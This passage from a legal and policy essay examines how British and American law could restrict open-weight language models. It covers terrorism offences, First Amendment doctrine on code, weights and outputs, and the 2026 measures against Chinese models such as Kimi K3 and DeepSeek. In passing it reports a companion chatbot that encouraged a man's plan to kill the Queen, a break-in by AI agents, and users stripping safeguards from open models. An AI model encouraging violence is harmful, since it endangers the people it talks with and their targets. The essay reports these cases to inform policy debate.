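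Britain's legal definition of terrorism includes serious violence for a political cause against foreign governments, even dictatorships. Exiles who fine-tuned a model on the speeches of an armed resistance movement could therefore be breaking the new law. An authoritarian government could also reuse the wording of section 72 to ban possession of anything "made or adapted" to insult the head of state. That ban would cover a model that dissidents keep offline, as the British law covers one kept by an abuser.

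Supporters of a wider offence can reply that a chatbot does more than a pamphlet because it answers doubts and adapts to its user. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen, after discussing his plan with a companion chatbot that encouraged him. But that chatbot was a commercial product that nobody had adapted for extremism, so an offence modelled on section 72 would not have covered it.

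Parliament could more easily justify an offence limited to models adapted to give practical help with attacks, since possessing much of the information they would provide is already a crime. Such an offence would not cover the Enclave's assistant, which tells wives to obey their husbands and calls former members traitors. To ban that model in private homes, Parliament would have to make it a crime to own a model that expresses opinions its owner may lawfully hold, write down and teach to their children.

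## United States: free-speech protection and the 2026 proposals on Chinese models

The First Amendment forbids laws that abridge the freedom of speech, and it binds every level of American government. It restricts what lawmakers can do about a model's opinions, and 4chan could also raise it if Ofcom tried to collect its fines in America. In 2026 federal officials considered several measures against Chinese open-weight models for reasons of security and trade. These measures give some idea of what a determined government could do to restrict a model once its weights are public.

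### What an American may have a model write

American law has no general offence of hate speech. In 2011 the Supreme Court upheld the free-speech rights of church members who had picketed a soldier's funeral with signs condemning gay people. In Germany, public incitement to hatred can bring up to five years in prison. Text that would break that law is usually lawful on an American website, whether a person or a model wrote it.

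The exceptions are narrow:

- **Incitement.** A speaker loses protection by intending to provoke imminent lawless action that is also likely to happen. The Supreme Court set this test in 1969, when it overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader.
- **True threats.** These are serious expressions of an intent to commit violence. Since 2023, prosecutors have also had to show that the speaker at least consciously disregarded the risk that others would take the words as a threat.
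- **Child abuse images.** The government may punish people for possessing images of real children, even at home.

The third exception covers generated images only in part. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that images made without any real child are protected speech unless they are obscene. Obscenity is a narrow category of sexual material without serious value. Congress then banned possessing obscene images of children, including computer-made ones. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of privately possessing such AI-generated images, relying on a 1969 ruling that people may keep obscene material at home. He let the charges of producing and distributing them stand. Prosecutors appealed the dismissal.

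If the invented Enclave were American, its assistant could lawfully tell wives to obey their husbands, and its school could let the assistant tell girls that women are inferior. Calling a former member a traitor would normally count as opinion, but a false statement that he had stolen from the school could lead to a defamation suit. If a member's company used the model to reject female applicants, employment law could apply to the hiring decision. Defamation and employment law would apply here to what someone did with the model's answers, so neither would apply to a household that only read them.

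The First Amendment does not bind private companies, so Apple and PayPal could refuse to deal with Gab over speech that the government had to tolerate.

### Code, weights and outputs

A law against a model could restrict the code that trains and runs it, its weights, or the text it produces. Of these, courts have considered only code in any depth, mostly in disputes over encryption in the 1990s.

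When Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, American export rules treated encryption software as a weapon and required him to get a licence. He sued. A district court in California held in 1996 that source code, the text that programmers write and read, is speech. An appeals court agreed in 1999, but withdrew its ruling to rehear the case and never issued another, so it does not bind later courts. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also protected source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that courts should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it.

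In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a hacker magazine had posted a program that unlocked DVDs. The appeals court in New York accepted that the program was partly expressive but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs, not any idea it conveyed.

Mark and Scher (2025) apply these cases to AI in *Governing AI R&D*. They conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, which engineers write in a readable language and discuss with each other, but probably not the weights. Nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one, and the weights are more like object code because they are instructions to a machine. Rozenshtein (2024) drew much the same distinction in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*.

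The comparison with object code is weaker support than it seems, because Bernstein's case did not involve object code and the appeals court left the question open. Mark and Scher themselves raise the objection that a language model's function is to produce expression, so its function is harder to separate from expression than a DVD program's. An article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, goes further and treats language models as "pure speech". On that view, a law restricting them would have to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, which requires a compelling purpose and the least restrictive means.

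A fine-tuned model may have a stronger claim to free-speech protection than the original. The Enclave's programmers chose every sermon in their training set because they wanted the model to spread their message, so giving the file to a cousin is rather like giving her a book of doctrine. A developer that trained on most of the internet would struggle to argue that its weights express a particular message. It faces a similar problem in copyright law, where Henderson and Lemley doubt that weights qualify for protection because nobody chose the individual numbers.

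Commentators agree more on whether the First Amendment protects model outputs than on why it does. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, bases protection on the public's right to receive information and the developer's right to make editorial choices, such as selecting training data. Peter Salib, a law professor, replies that speech is protected only when it is a communication from a protected speaker. He would give outputs the weaker protection that courts give to tools for speaking and listening, such as loudspeakers. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* gives the example of ChatGPT naming Paul as the best Beatle, an opinion that the user and everyone at OpenAI might not share. The article still accepts that some laws on outputs could be unconstitutional.

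Much of this dispute is about companies' rights, which matter less when people run a model themselves. Someone who publishes a generated text as their own opinion is speaking, and Mark and Scher think courts would protect this as human speech amplified by a tool. Someone who only reads the answers can invoke *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). The Post Office had held back a copy of the *Peking Review*, a Chinese government magazine, under a law that made people request "communist political propaganda" before they could receive it. The Supreme Court struck the law down because it burdened the reader's rights. An American who wants to read the Chinese government's account of Taiwan's history, as R1 gives it, is in a similar position, although the magazine had human authors.

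A law could also require developers to get approval before they publish weights. Courts are most suspicious of such prior restraints, which stop speech before anyone has heard it, but Mark and Scher expect courts to allow a licensing system for models if it has proper procedures. In a 1965 case on film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly and bear the burden of proof, with prompt review by a judge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing of weights because it is unclear whether weights are speech.

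### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that independent rankings placed the model among the three best in the world, though Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3 still trailed the strongest closed models.

Four days before Moonshot released the weights of K3, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused the company of "large scale distillation against U.S. models". Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Some specialists doubted that distillation explained K3's quality. One of them was Dean Ball, who works for OpenAI, one of the companies with most to gain from the accusation.

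Moonshot published the weights on schedule, so whatever Washington did next would come after the release.

The Entity List is the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. An American company generally needs a licence to export goods, software or technology to anyone on it. The list therefore restricts Moonshot's purchases from America but does little to stop Americans from downloading its free models. Z.ai, also called Zhipu, has been on the list since January 2025. Yet the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, notes that the weights of Z.ai's newest model are publicly available.

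Financial sanctions could go further by forbidding Americans to deal with Moonshot at all. But the emergency-powers law behind most sanctions exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption to block a ban on TikTok. No court is known to have ruled on whether the exemption covers model weights.

Officials also considered making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to a September article on Lawfare. This would have affected access within the United States far more, because it targeted businesses with American staff, servers and bank accounts. Congress had already taken a similar approach to TikTok in a 2024 law that exposed app stores and hosting companies to fines of up to $5,000 per user.

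The government has gone furthest with procurement, where it only has to control its own purchases. An order from the Department of Homeland Security bars civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and requires them to remove any they have. It also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), which quotes the official notice. Agencies can ask for exceptions, and the order does not apply to national security systems. The order is dated 24 July, the day after Kratsios's accusation, but the news came out only on 19 October. The order was therefore not a response to DeepSeek's new model, which was released a couple of days before the news, according to Chen (2026) in *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies*.

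Several bills would go further. The No Adversarial AI Act would ban models from all "foreign adversary" countries in federal systems, according to its sponsor in the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two others. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from buying software that relies on a restricted model. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill names ten Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and would bar the Defense Department from using their models or derivatives of them.

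The Senate bill's definition of a derivative includes any model made by fine-tuning, compressing, merging or distilling a restricted one. The American military therefore probably could not use Perplexity's R1 1776, even though Perplexity retrained it to remove DeepSeek's political limits.

The mildest option is a warning, such as the joint advisory that three agencies, including the FBI, issued in September. Congress was also considering a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)). The House committees' report, published on 20 November, has no legal force itself, but its 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws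 rebuke* (2026)).

| Option | Whom it acts on | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | American suppliers of the Chinese developer | No listing over distillation by mid-October, and none known since |
| Liability for hosting | Model hubs and cloud companies | Officials considered it; no known rule |
| Procurement ban | Federal agencies and their suppliers | In force for DeepSeek at civilian agencies; the wider bills are not known to have become law |
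| Official warnings | Companies choosing a model | Agencies' advisory in September; House report in November |

The Commerce Department also introduced a new rule on the supply of computing power in November (The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*). The restrictions cover some advanced computing outside China (EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026)). Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months and expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026)). The restrictions might delay K3's successor, but K3 itself stays available.

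### Would a ban work?

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, makes the most detailed case that a ban could work. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), he calls banning models simply for being open "a terrible idea". He objects to the Trump administration's voluntary safety reviews, which apparently exclude open models. He wants the government to test both open and closed models and ban those that fail.

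MacCarthy accepts that people would still share copies of a banned model. But most people get weights from a hub such as Hugging Face or run models on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all four companies. A ban would push dangerous models into illicit markets like those for stolen credit cards, which ordinary businesses avoid. Governments ban guns and child abuse images even though some people ignore the law, and he sees no reason to treat models differently.

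The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, says that copies of published weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop law-abiding American companies and researchers while "bad actors abroad would simply download them". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC, in a report reposted on Slashdot, that the government could bar itself and its contractors from buying Chinese models, but that a complete ban was "ultimately impossible".

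Who is right depends partly on the model's size, because few people can run a model as large as K3 without renting servers. If the large cloud companies refused to host it, most Americans would lose practical access to a self-hosted copy, though some could use a host abroad. The same refusal would hardly affect the Enclave's four-gigabyte model. Small models also tend to catch up with older large ones, so a ban on hosting the largest models would mainly delay wide access to their abilities rather than prevent it.

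The answer also depends on the ban's purpose. The House committees fear that American companies will come to depend on Chinese models as they once did on Huawei's cheap network equipment. Smalley reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes a programming tool, use such models for customer service, coding and taking inventory. These companies would obey a ban, so Peng's objection has little force if the goal is to reduce dependence. The objection is much stronger if the goal is to prevent cyberattacks, because an attacker needs only one copy and already intends to break the law. The ban could even hurt defenders such as Hugging Face, which relied on a Chinese model to investigate the break-in by AI agents.

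MacCarthy defends safety reviews against the objection that users can strip out an open model's safeguards, arguing that people can defeat a closed model's safeguards too. That is true, but the developer of a closed model can repair the safeguards and cut off the user. His argument works better for a test of what a model can do without its safeguards, which DeepSeek now plans to use when deciding on its own releases.

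Khawam argues that export controls can still work after weights become public, but only at the right chokepoints. A hosted model is much easier to control. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide. According to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026), the government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic had agreed to more safeguards. Moonshot could not have switched off downloaded copies of K3 under a similar order.

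In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Legislators would have to decide whether to forbid hosting, downloading, using or possessing a model, and each step in that order requires more intrusion into private computers. They would also have to define which models the ban covers. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. A definition as broad as the Senate's covers those products, but someone still has to trace them.

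Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers also ask what a ban would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it uses. Hugging Face is an American company with users worldwide, so if an American law made it delete K3, a hospital in Kenya could no longer download the model from there either.

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models and has agreed to buy Hugging Face, Microsoft rents out servers, and Meta publishes its own models, so all three have money at stake. Supporters of restrictions have interests too. Uren reports that a source close to the administration told Axios that the leading AI laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months.

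### Security, trade and viewpoints

The House committees' inquiry covered national security, cybersecurity and economic security (House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026)). Most of their evidence fits these subjects. For example, the final report describes attacks on South Korean banks in which the intruder reportedly used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model. But the report also warns that a model carries its developers' "priorities, assumptions, and choices" into an American company, and that those developers increasingly answer to Beijing.

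That last concern is closer to a value limit and would be harder to defend in court. When the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025, it relied on the risk that China would collect data about 170 million American users, a risk unrelated to the videos' content. Congress could make the same argument about DeepSeek's app, but not about a self-hosted copy of R1, which sends no data to China. A ban on self-hosting would need another reason, such as the model's cyberattack capabilities. If the reason were that R1 repeats the Communist Party's positions, the ban would resemble the law on the *Peking Review*.

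Such a ban would be unconstitutional even if model weights were not speech. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the Supreme Court struck down a city law against burning crosses and displaying other symbols that arouse anger over race or religion. The court assumed that the law covered only "fighting words", which the First Amendment does not protect, but held that the city could not single out particular subjects and views. By the same reasoning, Congress could perhaps ban all models that can hack into a bank, but it could not limit the ban to those that also praise the Chinese government or tell wives to obey their husbands.

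The government has more freedom when it chooses models for its own use. A July 2025 executive order requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful and "ideologically neutral", and names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to avoid. It restricts models' values, but only for federal purchases. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, McMullan and Frazier (2026) see the order as part of a wider federal effort to influence the values of models that millions of people use. They argue that regulating the documents in which developers set out a model's values would conflict with the First Amendment.

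Officials also cannot coerce private companies into doing what a law could not. In 2024 the Supreme Court held unanimously that a New York regulator would have violated the First Amendment if she had coerced insurers into dropping the National Rifle Association because of its views on guns, as the group alleged. If an official threatened Hugging Face with an investigation unless it deleted the Enclave's model, the Enclave could sue on the same ground. But it would have no constitutional claim if Hugging Face deleted the model because its own staff found it demeaning to women.
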